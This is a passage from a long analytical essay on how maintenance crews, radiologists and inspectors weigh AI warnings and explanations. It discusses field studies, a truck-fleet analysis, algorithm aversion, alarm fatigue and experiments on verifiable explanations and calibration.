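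Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to question a tool's results if the tool reduces their uncertainty, they have time, and they have other rich sources of evidence. All three conditions favoured the lung department, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. They also argue that when experts don't engage with a tool, the arrangement is close to automation. That is true of experts who accept its results without thinking, but the radiologists who ignored the tool were making the diagnosis themselves, much as they had before.

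The hospital's radiologists also had more authority over their tool than the Swiss railway's technicians had over theirs. A radiologist committed to a view before seeing the tool's result and then wrote the final report, whereas a railway technician received the system's finding first, as a job to carry out. Neither tool gave reasons for its results, but only the radiologists could set a result aside without explaining why. Much of the inequality that ethnographers describe therefore seems to come from the order of work and from who signs the record, both of which an employer can change.

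It is unclear whether letting experts overrule the tool leads to better diagnoses. One patient came back for more images because a radiologist had worried about an area that the tool hadn't marked. A colleague judged the area benign from the new images, so the tool may have been right. But the department didn't receive full information about patients' later health, and Lebovitz and colleagues could not say whether ignoring the tool had helped or harmed them. Researchers still disagree about how to combine experts and AI tools. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the radiologists' society RSNA, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

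### Where experience runs out

The lung specialists were experienced doctors, but they valued their tool and wanted it to correct them because they knew what they missed. Some areas of the lung lie behind ribs, where a nodule is hard to see on a scan. One radiologist said the tool occasionally picked up something real that she had looked at and ignored. When it broke down one afternoon, she phoned the technician, worked on another case while she waited, and only reluctantly wrote her report without it.

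Maintenance workers can also miss faults, since a pump with an early crack in its bearing can still sound fine. Experience may also be a poor guide to early warnings because of how workers acquire it. The Swiss technicians had learned when a switch needed attention by dealing with blades that were getting stuck. The diagnostic system issued tickets earlier, for switches in a state the technicians had previously had little reason to think about, so a ticket may have seemed unnecessary only because it was early.

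Harry, by contrast, knew something about the switch's history. It had been serviced recently, which affects what an error message means whether or not anyone can hear or feel the fault. Workers are probably most worth listening to when they know this kind of thing, such as a recent repair, an unusual load or a sensor that has come loose before. A doubt based only on how the machine seems today deserves less weight if the warning is about damage nobody could sense yet.

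The people who build warning systems need this knowledge too. In *Generative mechanisms of AI implementation*, Stohr, Ollig and colleagues studied predictive maintenance projects at four medium-sized German machinery firms and a large carmaker. The data scientists relied on mechanics and other staff to interpret their results, particularly while training the models. But some employees feared that a data model would replace their know-how, and their reluctance to help limited the quality of the results. Letting staff experiment with the systems reduced this resistance, partly because they came to understand how the predictions worked.

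Mechanics who expect a model to make them redundant have a reason to withhold what they know, and the model is worse without that knowledge. The model would then displace their knowledge without capturing it. However, the evidence for their fears is second-hand. Stohr and colleagues interviewed 23 people, including managers, engineers, data scientists and researchers, but list no mechanics, and the clearest description of the fear of replacement comes from a manager.

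### How often the veteran is right

Field studies of this kind often reveal things that a survey would not have asked about. A questionnaire on trust, for example, would be unlikely to ask whether oiling a switch disturbs its sensor. Field studies also show how one thing leads to another, as when a crew that distrusts a system keeps answering its tickets and feels less responsible for the switches.

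We can't tell from these cases how common any of this is. Röhl describes the technicians of one national railway in 2017, and Thalwil is a single incident. Lebovitz and colleagues saw many diagnoses but only three departments, all in one well-funded hospital. Even if those three were a random sample, finding one that engaged with its tool would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. They also chose places that were already using AI, so they would have missed departments that had tried a tool and given it up.

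Neither study measured how often experienced workers were right to disagree. A plant could do so cheaply by asking technicians to write down, before they open a machine, whether they expect to find damage. Suppose they do this for 200 warnings and doubt 60 of them. If they then find damage in 6 of those 60 machines and in 70 of the other 140, their doubts are informative, and a manager should consider them when deciding which machines to stop. If they find it in 23 of the 60 and 53 of the 140, the rate is 38 percent in both groups, and their doubts add nothing. This would give managers a record of technicians' diagnoses to compare with the system's, though it would not test the technicians' sense of how long a part will last.

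Harry's theory needs a different test. The railway could take the switches due for routine oiling, oil a random half this week, and leave the rest until next week. Simply comparing recently oiled switches with all the others would be misleading, because crews are more likely to oil switches that already give trouble. If the freshly oiled half produced more error messages during the week, Harry would be right, and the crew's precaution at Thalwil might have caused its next ticket.

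## The view that workers reject too many good warnings

Many people who study or sell predictive maintenance think the usual problem is that crews reject good warnings without good reason. They worry more about crews that ignore a system than about crews that follow it blindly. A plant would have to conclude that its own crew had this problem if it recorded technicians' doubts and found them no better than chance.

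A planner may refuse to adopt a system and keep scheduling work by the calendar or from experience, or a crew may use the system but dismiss some of its warnings. Research on acceptance deals mainly with planners and other potential adopters, while the best evidence on dismissed warnings comes from a fleet of trucks.

### Why planners turn the advice down

*Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, by van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology (2022), makes the fullest case that refusal of machine advice is a serious problem in maintenance. It reports that earlier research repeatedly found that decision-makers refuse the advice predictive maintenance systems give. The group reviewed studies of workplaces, forecasting and maintenance, drew ten propositions from them, and asked six experts from universities and industry whether the propositions were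 relevant.

Four conditions for adoption emerged: people need to trust the model or those who made it, have some control over the decision, and have enough time and mental capacity to deal with the advice, and the organisation has to give the decision to the right people. A hypothetical planner at a waterworks might trust the software but have forty other jobs to schedule that morning. Or she might have the time but no authority to take a pump out of service, so her refusal would have nothing to do with what she thinks of the warning.

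The group followed this up with interviews at two companies, which Van Oudenhoven describes in *Behavioral Maintenance Management*. Only planners decide when maintenance happens at the private company, while technicians can also decide at the public one. The interviewers asked people about their current software and how they would respond to something more advanced. Such answers can reveal motives, but they are weak evidence of what people will do. Skitka's students, for example, had a low opinion of their flying aid but followed it anyway. The group also planned experiments that vary how much control people have and how the system words its advice, first online and then, if possible, with companies.

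The project has since produced a doctoral thesis, *Human-Centric Predictive Maintenance* (2025), and a study of employees' views of their jobs before and after a system is introduced. PrimaVera, the research consortium to which van Oudenhoven belonged, also offers companies a method for analysing how maintenance staff experience new technology, but warns that it cannot objectively assess the technology itself. Interviews about refusal can likewise show why a planner rejected a warning, but not whether the warning was correct.

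Researchers disagree about the remedy. Demerouti (2026), in *Human AI from JD-R*, traces resistance to developers who design for automation and neglect how people actually do the work, which implies that the software needs to change. Golightly (2018) puts more weight on technical competence in the firms that use such systems, so training would help. Transport Topics' *AI Moves From Buzzword to Practical Tool* reports a truck-fleet panel's advice to find technicians who like AI and have them win over "more skeptical veteran technicians".

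If the veterans are right to be sceptical, persuading them to accept more warnings will lose money. At a plant where a replacement costs $2,000 and a breakdown $5,000, each repair prompted by the system that was right 14 times in 100 would cost on average $1,300 more than it saves. A campaign that raised acceptance from 40 warnings in 100 to 80 would succeed by that measure but lose the plant $52,000 for every 100 warnings. Higher acceptance is useful only if the warnings are worth following, or if people accept the correct ones.

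### Visible mistakes and repeated false alarms

Some people may reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In one of their experiments, people used details of business students' applications to predict how well the students had done, and chose whether their reward would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to choose it than people who had not, even though its forecasts were better than their own.

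Overruling a good system can lead to worse decisions. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins discusses an experiment in which recruiters had help from an AI. Those with the better AI overrode it often enough to cut accuracy from 85 to 74 percent. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one, but notes that the researchers had planned to judge the recruiters mainly on a different measure. Algorithm aversion is also far from universal. In other experiments, people preferred advice when they believed it came from an algorithm.

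Dietvorst's result applies only when people see the algorithm's mistakes. A crew that replaces every suspect part seldom sees them, but a crew that ignores warnings discovers nearly all the false alarms, because the machines keep running. If one warning in seven is right, a technician who ignores ten has about a 21 percent chance of seeing no breakdowns, and will probably see only one or two. So a crew that starts out sceptical collects evidence that seems to justify its scepticism, even if the warnings are well worth following given the plant's costs.

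Repeated false alarms can also make people respond less, even if they have no general dislike of algorithms. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, students had to respond to warning signals while working on another task. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the signals were genuine. For about nine in ten students, the share of signals they responded to roughly matched the share that were genuine. The rest tended to respond to all signals or none.

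This habit, which psychologists call probability matching, is usually a mistake. The earlier pump, with a 14 percent risk of failure, costs $1,000 if the crew repairs it and $1,400 on average if it doesn't. A crew that repairs a random 14 percent of such pumps pays about $1,344 per warning, so it gives up most of the $400 per warning it could save by repairing them all. Responding to only some warnings makes sense if the crew can tell which pumps are likelier to fail, or if some repairs cost more than others.

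### Seven hundred trucks

*Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) uses a record of what technicians did after each warning and what happened to the machines, which the interview studies lacked. The draft dates from January 2024, and Harris (2025) still listed it among his working papers in July 2025, under the title *Human Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*.

The trucks belong to a large American company that makes and distributes consumer goods. Several hundred technicians decide when to repair the engines, and each typically looks after 30 to 60 trucks. A truck's computer issues fault codes according to several thousand factory-set rules, and the median truck produces 136 codes a month. A technician with 45 such trucks would receive about 6,000 codes a month. The technicians say a very large share of these codes are false alarms, and Harris and Yellen agree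 that responding to every code would be a mistake.

In March 2020 the company bought prediction software, called PredictFix in the paper. It reads the same sensor measurements and fault codes, and issues a warning when it calculates that a component has a high risk of failing. Managers labelled some kinds of warning, such as an overheating engine, high-severity and others, such as a coolant leak, medium-severity. The technicians already had all the underlying data, so in principle they could have worked out everything the software reported, but nobody can watch thousands of readings a day from each of 45 trucks.

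Harris and Yellen compared a period of about six months before the software arrived, with 530 trucks, with the period from March 2021 to November 2022, with 693 trucks. They had no similar fleet without the software for comparison, so they needed another way to find out how technicians would have treated the same trucks without warnings. They trained a model to reproduce PredictFix's warnings and ran it on the earlier data to identify the weeks when the software would have issued one.

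In the earlier period, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to repair a truck in a week when it would have had a high-severity warning than in the week before. They had evidently recognised some of the danger signs by themselves. Once they had the software, the increase was 26.3 points. The 18-point difference is the estimated effect of the warning itself, which is large given that the chance of a repair in any given week was only 10.5 percent.

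Yet technicians repaired only 36.6 percent of the trucks in the week of a high-severity warning. Someone who believes that workers reject too many good warnings could cite this figure, because the technicians didn't do what the warning seemed to call for in nearly two out of three cases.

### How often the warnings were right

Whether 36.6 percent is too low depends partly on how many of the warnings were correct. Harris and Yellen don't give that figure, but it follows from others that they do give. High-severity warnings coincided with 21.4 percent of breakdowns, and appeared in 2.3 percent of the weeks without one. After the software arrived, trucks broke down in about 1.7 percent of truck-weeks, a truck-week being one truck observed for one week. If *b* is the breakdown rate, *t* the share of breakdowns with a warning and *f* the share of other weeks with one, then

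$$P(\text{breakdown} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f} = \frac{0.017 \times 0.214}{0.017 \times 0.214 + 0.983 \times 0.023} \approx 0.14$$

The same calculation for 10,000 truck-weeks gives these numbers.

| | Breakdown | No breakdown | Total | Share with a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity warning | 36 | 226 | 262 | 14% |
| No high-severity warning | 134 | 9,604 | 9,738 | 1.4% |
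| All truck-weeks | 170 | 9,830 | 10,000 | 1.7% |

So about 14 percent of high-severity warnings coincided with a breakdown. This estimate is based on rounded figures and probably understates how good the warnings were, because some repairs must have prevented breakdowns. If none of the repaired trucks broke down that week, all 36 breakdowns were among the 166 trucks that the technicians left alone, a rate of about 22 percent. If the repaired trucks would have broken down at the same rate without repair, then about 22 percent of all the warnings were correct. A warning also counts as a false alarm here if the truck broke down a week or two later.

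Breakdowns are so rare that even a nearly optimal warning is usually wrong, so six wrong warnings out of seven don't necessarily indicate a bad system. A truck with a high-severity warning was about eight times as likely to break down that week as the average truck. Harris and Yellen also built the best predictor they could from the same data. The high-severity warnings came close to matching it, though the medium-severity ones fell well short.

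The costs make the right response even less obvious. The average work order cost $128 more in the later period, an increase of 20.6 percent, which implies an average of roughly $750. People at the company told the researchers that a reasonable estimate for the cost of a breakdown was $5,000 to $10,000, including late deliveries and unhappy drivers. The repair threshold is therefore about 15 percent at the lower estimate and 7.5 percent at the higher one. If the chance of a breakdown is 14 percent, an average warning is just below the first threshold and well above the second. If the chance is 22 percent, it is above both. These calculations leave out the cost of taking a truck off the road and the benefit of a repair in later weeks, but they show that a technician could reasonably have left many of these trucks alone.

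### What the technicians seem to have believed

The raw figures show no clear improvement in the fleet's performance, although improvement would be expected if the warnings were informative and technicians responded to them. The share of truck-weeks with a repair fell from 10.8 to 10.5 percent, and the share with a breakdown rose from 1.4 to 1.7 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

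Harris and Yellen suspected that rising costs had hidden the benefit. The second period fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when parts could be hard to get, and the workshops had about 12 percent more open jobs per truck than before. To separate the software's effect from that of costs, the researchers built a model in which a technician repairs a truck when they judge the risk of a breakdown to be above the repair threshold. The full version also accounts for how a repair this week affects the truck's condition in later weeks.

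The researchers inferred what the technicians believed from their choices, without asking them. They could do this because some things affect only the cost of a repair and others mainly affect the risk of a breakdown. For example, if technicians repair fewer trucks when the workshop is full, that is evidence about costs, whereas repairing more trucks after a certain pattern of fault codes is evidence about what they think the codes mean.

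The researchers then checked these inferred beliefs against the breakdowns of trucks that technicians had not repaired. Given one truck that broke down in a given week and one that did not, technicians would have judged the first riskier about 60 percent of the time before the software arrived, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the software, they did so about 70 percent of the time, and the researchers' best predictor was right 78 percent of the time. The comparison is a real test of the model because the researchers had used almost no information about breakdowns to estimate the beliefs.

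Finally, they simulated 500,000 years of truck use with each set of beliefs, keeping costs at their earlier level. The better beliefs saved $240 per truck per year, about 85 percent of what a technician who knew the true risk could have saved. That figure assumes a breakdown costs $5,000. If it costs $10,000, every dollar figure in the simulation doubles, so the saving is $480. The published range of $240 to $480 therefore comes from two assumed breakdown costs and doesn't measure the estimate's uncertainty.

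The estimate depends on strong assumptions. One is that technicians know nothing about the risk of a breakdown beyond what the sensor data, fault codes and repair history contain. This rules out the sort of knowledge Harry claimed to have about the Swiss railway switches. If a mechanic repairs an engine because it sounds wrong, the model treats the decision as if that repair happened to be cheap. The comparison also attributes to the software every improvement in the technicians' judgement between the two periods, including any that came from another year or two of experience.

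### Relying on the absence of a warning

The company's managers bought the software to find trucks that were about to break down, but in the simulation the savings came from technicians making fewer repairs. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. At $5,000 a breakdown, the increase amounts to roughly one more breakdown a year for every 83 trucks. This is a good bargain for delivery trucks but might be a terrible one for helicopters.

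Harris and Yellen suggest that the absence of a warning helped technicians recognise trucks they could leave alone. Yet by the figures in the table, 134 of every 170 breakdowns came without a high-severity warning. The risk of a breakdown was 1.7 percent for all trucks and only slightly lower, at 1.4 percent, for those without such a warning. Medium-severity warnings preceded some of the 134 breakdowns, but it still seems odd that such weak evidence of a truck's health could save so much money.

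Part of the answer is that technicians without the software overestimated the risk of a breakdown by at least ten percentage points in 2.2 percent of the simulation's truck-weeks. Suppose a repair costs $500, and fault codes persuade a technician that a truck has a 12 percent chance of a $5,000 breakdown. The repair looks worthwhile, because the expected loss is $600. If the true chance is 2 percent, the expected loss is only $100, and leaving the truck alone saves $400 on average. The software can prevent this unnecessary repair by correcting the technician's estimate, without having to prove that the truck is healthy.

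The absence of a warning is most reassuring when the technician's fear comes from data that the software also uses. If a technician is worried about a fault code and there is no warning, the software has calculated a fairly low risk even with the code included. But if the technician has heard a knocking sound that no sensor picks up, the absence of a warning is much less reassuring, as with the gearbox that had a metal fragment in its oil.

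Repairs may also have dropped because the software protected technicians from blame. Harris and Yellen mention that a cautious technician might do too many repairs for fear of criticism, and that the absence of a warning could then provide "cover" if the truck broke down. A lenient recommendation seemed to give Albright's bail judges the same protection. Where technicians had been repairing too much, this protection would save the company money. But they would be just as protected if a change of engine made the software worse at detecting faults, so they would have no reason to become more careful.

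Acting on warnings and relaxing when there are none are separate habits, and a company can't judge one from the other. A technician might ignore most high-severity warnings and still trust a clear screen completely. To judge how technicians respond to warnings, a manager needs to know how many of the trucks with warnings would have broken down. Judging their trust in a clear screen requires knowing how many of the breakdowns came without a warning.

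### Discretion or neglect

A technician who doesn't repair a truck after a high-severity warning may have good reasons. The part may be unavailable, the workshop may be full, or other data may suggest the warning is false. Harris and Yellen show that a technician should use discretion even if the warnings are as good as a simple yes-or-no signal can be, because the cost of a repair varies by truck and by week. But the technician may also have missed the warning or misunderstood what the software does.

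The model's results suggest that technicians used their discretion well. A technician who knew the true risk would have saved only about $43 more per truck per year than the technicians with the software. By the figures above, each truck had about 0.9 high-severity warnings per year with no repair in the same week. Even if all of the $43 came from those warnings, ignoring one would have cost the company about $50 on average. This is a rough bound, since the $43 comes from a simulation that used the earlier period's costs. But if technicians had often ignored warnings about trucks that clearly needed a repair, the loss should have been much larger.

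This argument depends on the model, which could attribute some neglect to high costs. The researchers can't observe every reason why a repair might be expensive in a given week, so they include a random cost that only the technician knows. In the model, a technician who overlooks a warning because the phone rang is indistinguishable from one who found that the repair would cost too much. The estimated random costs varied 42 percent more in the later period. Harris and Yellen plausibly attribute this to shortages during the pandemic, but missed warnings could have produced the same pattern.

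The claim that refusal is the more common failure remains unproven. The acceptance studies provide good evidence that people often refuse these systems, but they don't measure how often the refusals were mistakes. In the one fleet where anyone has estimated the cost of the mistakes, they seem to have cost little once technicians had the software. That software's high-severity warnings were nearly optimal, and the firm, like other private fleets, had a history of rewarding technicians for how well their vehicles did. The software also gave a prediction and left the decision to the technician, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess discuss recommendations that people feel they must justify rejecting. A plant with a worse system, or stricter rules about following it, could get very different results.

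A company could learn more about the warnings its technicians reject by looking at the machines they left running. Suppose technicians receive 100 warnings, of which 14 are right, and leave 63 of the machines running. If they chose those machines with no knowledge of the risk, about 9 of the 63 should break down.

| Why the technicians left the machines alone | Breakdowns among the 63 | Cost of repairing those machines |
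|---|---|---|
| They could recognise false alarms | Well below 9 | About average |
| The repairs were too expensive that week | About 9 | Above average |
| They missed or disbelieved the warnings | About 9 | About average |

Breakdown counts would not distinguish technicians who saved money by skipping expensive repairs from those who weren't paying attention. The company also has to know what each repair would have cost at the time. Even then, the two groups are hard to tell apart when the workshop is crowded, because crowding makes repairs more expensive and leaves technicians less time to read warnings. Logging which warnings technicians opened and why they left the machine running would help. The company should also allow more than a week for a response. A technician who orders a part on the day of the warning and fits it ten days later has acted on the warning, but the 36.6 percent figure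 would not include that repair.

To test for the effect of false alarms, the company could also compare how often technicians accept a warning just after a similar one has proved false with how often they do so just after one has proved right. If the two groups of warnings are equally accurate and the repairs equally expensive, a much lower acceptance rate after false alarms would suggest that technicians were reacting too strongly to the last mistake they saw. A slightly lower rate could be reasonable early on, when technicians are still learning from each result how good the system is. After several hundred warnings, one more false alarm should hardly change their opinion of it.

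## Whether reasons and stated confidence make a diagnosis checkable

Unless the truck technicians could tell which warnings were right, they could do no better than obey or ignore them all. Many developers hope to help by having the system show reasons for its diagnosis or a confidence level. Explainable AI is the usual name for methods that show how a model got from its data to its output. Pashami and colleagues say maintenance staff might want an explanation to show where the problem is, how serious it is, which repair plan suits it, and what caused it. They see no agreement on which explanations are relevant in maintenance, and say that most research has aimed to win users' trust or help developers debug the model. Winning trust is an odd goal if users are supposed to catch the system's errors, because a persuasive reason for a wrong diagnosis makes it harder to spot.

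### A frequency to look for

Suppose a system reports damage to a pump bearing's outer race, the track in its fixed outer ring. The bearing has nine balls, and the inner ring turns with the shaft 30 times a second. Each ball is a fifth as wide as the circle the balls' centres follow. The balls press straight outwards (a zero contact angle).

If the balls roll without sliding, their centres move at half the speed of the inner ring's surface. At these proportions, the set of balls goes round the bearing 12 times a second. Nine balls then pass any given point on the outer race 9 × 12 = 108 times a second, so a crack there produces 108 knocks a second. The general formula is

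$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{N}{2}\, f_s \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\theta\right) = \frac{9}{2} \times 30 \times (1 - 0.2) = 108 \text{ Hz}$$

where *N* is the number of balls, *f*ₛ the shaft's speed in turns per second, *d* the diameter of a ball, *D* the diameter of the circle its centre follows, and *θ* the contact angle.

A technician with a vibration meter can look for a peak at 108 Hz and at its multiples, such as 216 and 324 Hz. Other faults should cause peaks at other frequencies. A crack in the inner race, which turns with the shaft, would meet a ball 162 times a second and cause a peak at 162 Hz. An unbalanced shaft or a badly aligned coupling mostly causes peaks at 30 Hz and its multiples. The technician can also slow the pump to 25 turns a second, which should move the peak to 90 Hz. A peak caused by a neighbouring machine would stay at 108 Hz.

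The balls in a real bearing slide a little, so the peak may be a percent or two away from 108 Hz. Early damage can also be too faint to stand out from the noise, which makes a missing peak weaker evidence than a clear one. The technician can now check the diagnosis while the pump runs, but the prognosis is as hard to check as before, because even a clear peak doesn't show whether the bearing will last 30 days.

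### Rankings of what influenced the model

A more common kind of explanation, called feature importance, ranks measurements by how much they influenced the model's diagnosis. It might give vibration a weight of 0.5, temperature 0.3 and motor current 0.2. The technician can confirm that vibration is high, but a cracked bearing race, a bent shaft or a heavier load could have raised it, and the ranking does little to show which one did.

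Some rankings describe the model as a whole rather than the machine being diagnosed. Dimidov et al. (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X in Heavy-Duty Scania Trucks*, say that engineers need to understand the reasoning behind each maintenance suggestion. Yet their chart shows global feature importance, meaning how much each measurement matters to the model overall. The model sorted 5,045 test trucks into five classes by how close a component was to failing. It put 3,052 of them in the most urgent class, but 2,928 of those belonged in the least urgent. That many false alarms may be acceptable if breakdowns cost enough, and the model had the lowest cost of the four compared. But the chart is the same for all 3,052 trucks, so a mechanic can't use it to pick out the 124 that were closer to failure.

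Ranking the sensors by their influence on a single warning can at least expose an obvious mistake. If the most influential sensor is one that the crew disconnected last week, they can discount the warning. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark on the scan that lies outside the lung. Explanations rarely expose errors this clearly, because a model often goes wrong for a believable reason. A model may also be right despite a bad reason, so a technician who notices the disconnected sensor still has to check whether the pump is working properly.

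### Checking has to be cheap

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. In their main example, a maze may take several minutes to solve, but if a computer draws the route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting the words that led a model to classify a film review as positive is much less useful, because those words may praise the special effects in a review that goes on to call the film terrible.

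Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether people working with an AI and its explanations did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five tasks where the explanations allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than the people or the AI alone. The match between verifiable explanations and better performance is suspiciously perfect. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, and some of their classifications look like close calls. For example, they count written reasons for answers about long texts as unverifiable in one experiment but verifiable in another, where the reasons were interactive.

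The maze experiments are a better test because the researchers varied how hard it was to check the same kind of answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked online participants which of a maze's four exits they could reach. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

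In the first experiment, with 340 people, drawing the route made no clear difference to how many wrong exits people accepted in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. This is probably because checking a route saves little effort when the maze is easy to solve anyway. Spelling out the route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation at any maze size, presumably because following the words was tedious. In a later experiment, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

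People seem to check more when checking is easy and a correct answer is worth more to them, which is roughly sensible. The effort of checking can't explain every missed error, since some students in the life-support simulation looked up every reading they needed and still missed the contradiction. The maze explanations also contained a visible error whenever the answer was wrong, which is rare in real explanations.

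In a small follow-up, the researchers made the error even more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. A maintenance system couldn't do this, because software that could detect where its own reasoning went wrong could correct the diagnosis instead.

Fok and Weld propose a variation that is closer to the technician's problem. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, drawing one route proves little, because another might be shorter. They expect people to do better if the computer draws all three, but they haven't tested this. Likewise, a warning of an outer race fault would be easier to judge if it showed the vibration at 108, 162 and 30 Hz together, so that the technician could compare the possible faults.

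### Reasons for a hydraulic diagnosis

The experiment closest to maintenance found no clear benefit from explanations. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, gave 24 chemical engineering students an aid that classified a valve, pump or cooler as normal, slightly faulty or failed. Each student judged 48 cases, eight of which the aid got wrong. Depending on the block of cases, the screen showed no reasons, the weight of each measurement, the if-then rules behind the estimate, or both the weights and the rules. No display significantly changed how often students identified the right state or rejected wrong advice, how long they took, or how much they trusted the aid.

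The students already had a complete procedure for working out the answer. They read five values from graphs, compared them with thresholds and averaged the resulting probabilities. Someone who had done all that had little need of the aid's reasons, like someone who had already solved a small maze. Otherwise the result would be surprising, because the researchers had designed the aid's errors so that its reasons could reveal them. In four cases it used a measurement that the company's rules excluded, and in the other four it gave too much weight to an unreliable one.

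The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Each student saw only two wrong estimates with each display, for a total of 48 decisions per display. Based on the published figures, showing the weights could have multiplied the odds of rejecting a wrong estimate by about 0.6 to 3.4. "Wrong" meant inconsistent with the company's procedure, so Rajabiyazdi and colleagues tested whether students could check a calculation. A technician may also have to judge whether a correctly calculated diagnosis matches the pump's actual condition.

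### Circuit boards, X-rays and chocolate

Explanations improved decisions at a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 workers inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, a task copied from a real job at the factory. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the AI had flagged a possible defect. The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

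| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| **Radiologists** | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of sound items that people judged correctly and the share of defective items that they judged correctly. Both groups did worse than the AI would have done alone when they had no heatmaps, and slightly better than it when they did. Neither group took longer with heatmaps.

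Like the 108 Hz frequency, the heatmap showed the factory workers where to look. They also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, so they could see for themselves whether a component was missing. A heatmap can direct a radiologist to a shadow without making clear what the shadow is. The radiologists improved because they agreed with the AI more often when it was right, but they also seem to have agreed with it more often when it was wrong.

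The overruling rates are less reliable than they look, because the AI's accuracy implies that it misjudged only about five images in each experiment. A different five might have given different rates. The factory result also concerns defects that were already visible in a photograph, whereas an early warning about a bearing usually concerns damage that nobody can see.

Telling people where to look is risky if the location is wrong. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection at a chocolate factory. In their second experiment, 30 volunteers had five seconds to find a tiny fracture in a mould of 81 chocolate bars. A simulated AI first labelled the mould faulty or intact, and in half of the experiment a red box also marked the supposed fault.

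A correctly placed box cut errors from 32.7 to 1.9 percent. When the AI was right that the mould was faulty but put the box around a sound bar, errors rose from 29.3 to 54.1 percent. Eye tracking suggests that many people checked the marked bar, found it intact and apparently concluded that the whole mould was fine. They looked at the real fracture in 54 percent of cases with a misplaced box, compared with 75 percent with no box.

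The boxes still cut errors overall from 24.3 to 12.5 percent, because most of them were in the right place. When the AI reported a fault in a sound mould, the boxes also helped people dismiss the false alarm roughly a second sooner, without making them less accurate. But the misplaced boxes show how a checkable explanation can mislead someone who checks only what it mentions. A technician who is told to look for 108 Hz might find nothing there and clear the bearing, without noticing a peak at 162 Hz from a cracked inner race. The instructions should therefore include checking the whole vibration spectrum.

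Other explanations make advice more persuasive without giving people anything to check. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), 121 online participants decided whether to approve loans, with advice from an AI that was wrong on 4 of the 12 applications. Some participants saw how much money the AI expected them to gain or lose from each choice. In these preliminary results, they followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanation or a ranking of features, especially when the advice was wrong. Maintenance software gives a similar reason when it predicts that an immediate repair will save $4,000. The figure is easy to understand, but it depends on what would have happened without the repair, which nobody will observe. A manager who knows what a breakdown costs might spot an absurd figure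 more easily than these participants, who needed no experience of lending.

### What a stated 70 percent promises

A probability gives no reasons, but workers can compare it with the repair threshold, so it may be more useful to them than a bare warning. The system has to be calibrated, however: of the warnings it gives at 70 percent, about 70 percent should come true if nobody intervenes. In symbols, for every stated probability *p*,

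$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

A useful system has to be calibrated and also give higher probabilities of failure to the machines that are more likely to fail. If 3 percent of a plant's pumps fail every month, a program that gives every pump a 3 percent chance of failing that month is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose which pumps to repair.

Calibration is hardest to measure for the most serious warnings, because repairs prevent anyone from seeing whether the machines would have failed. Suppose a system gives 1,000 pumps a 5 percent chance of failing this month and another 100 a 70 percent chance. The crew leaves the 1,000 running, and 52 fail, close to the expected 50. It repairs the other 100, and none fails. The plant now has good evidence that the 5 percent estimates are calibrated, but no such evidence for the 70 percent estimates. The true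 chance for those pumps might be only 20 percent. That error wouldn't change what the crew should do if repair is worthwhile above a 10 percent chance of failure, but if the threshold is 40 percent, the crew should have left all 100 pumps alone.

Confidence in a diagnosis is easier to calibrate than confidence in a prediction of failure, because the repair gives the workshop a part to examine. If the system gives a 70 percent chance that a bearing's outer race is cracked, the workshop can open 100 bearings with that estimate and count the cracked ones, allowing for cracks that its inspection misses. The system could therefore give separate probabilities for damage and for failure within 30 days, so that the plant knows that opening the bearings tests only the damage estimate.

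### Doubt, ignorance and a way to be wrong

Many warnings use words such as "likely" or "imminent" instead of a number. One technician may take "likely" to mean 55 percent and another 90 percent, and no record of outcomes could show which of them had interpreted the word correctly. The way a system expresses certainty also affects how much people rely on it, according to a research review by Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

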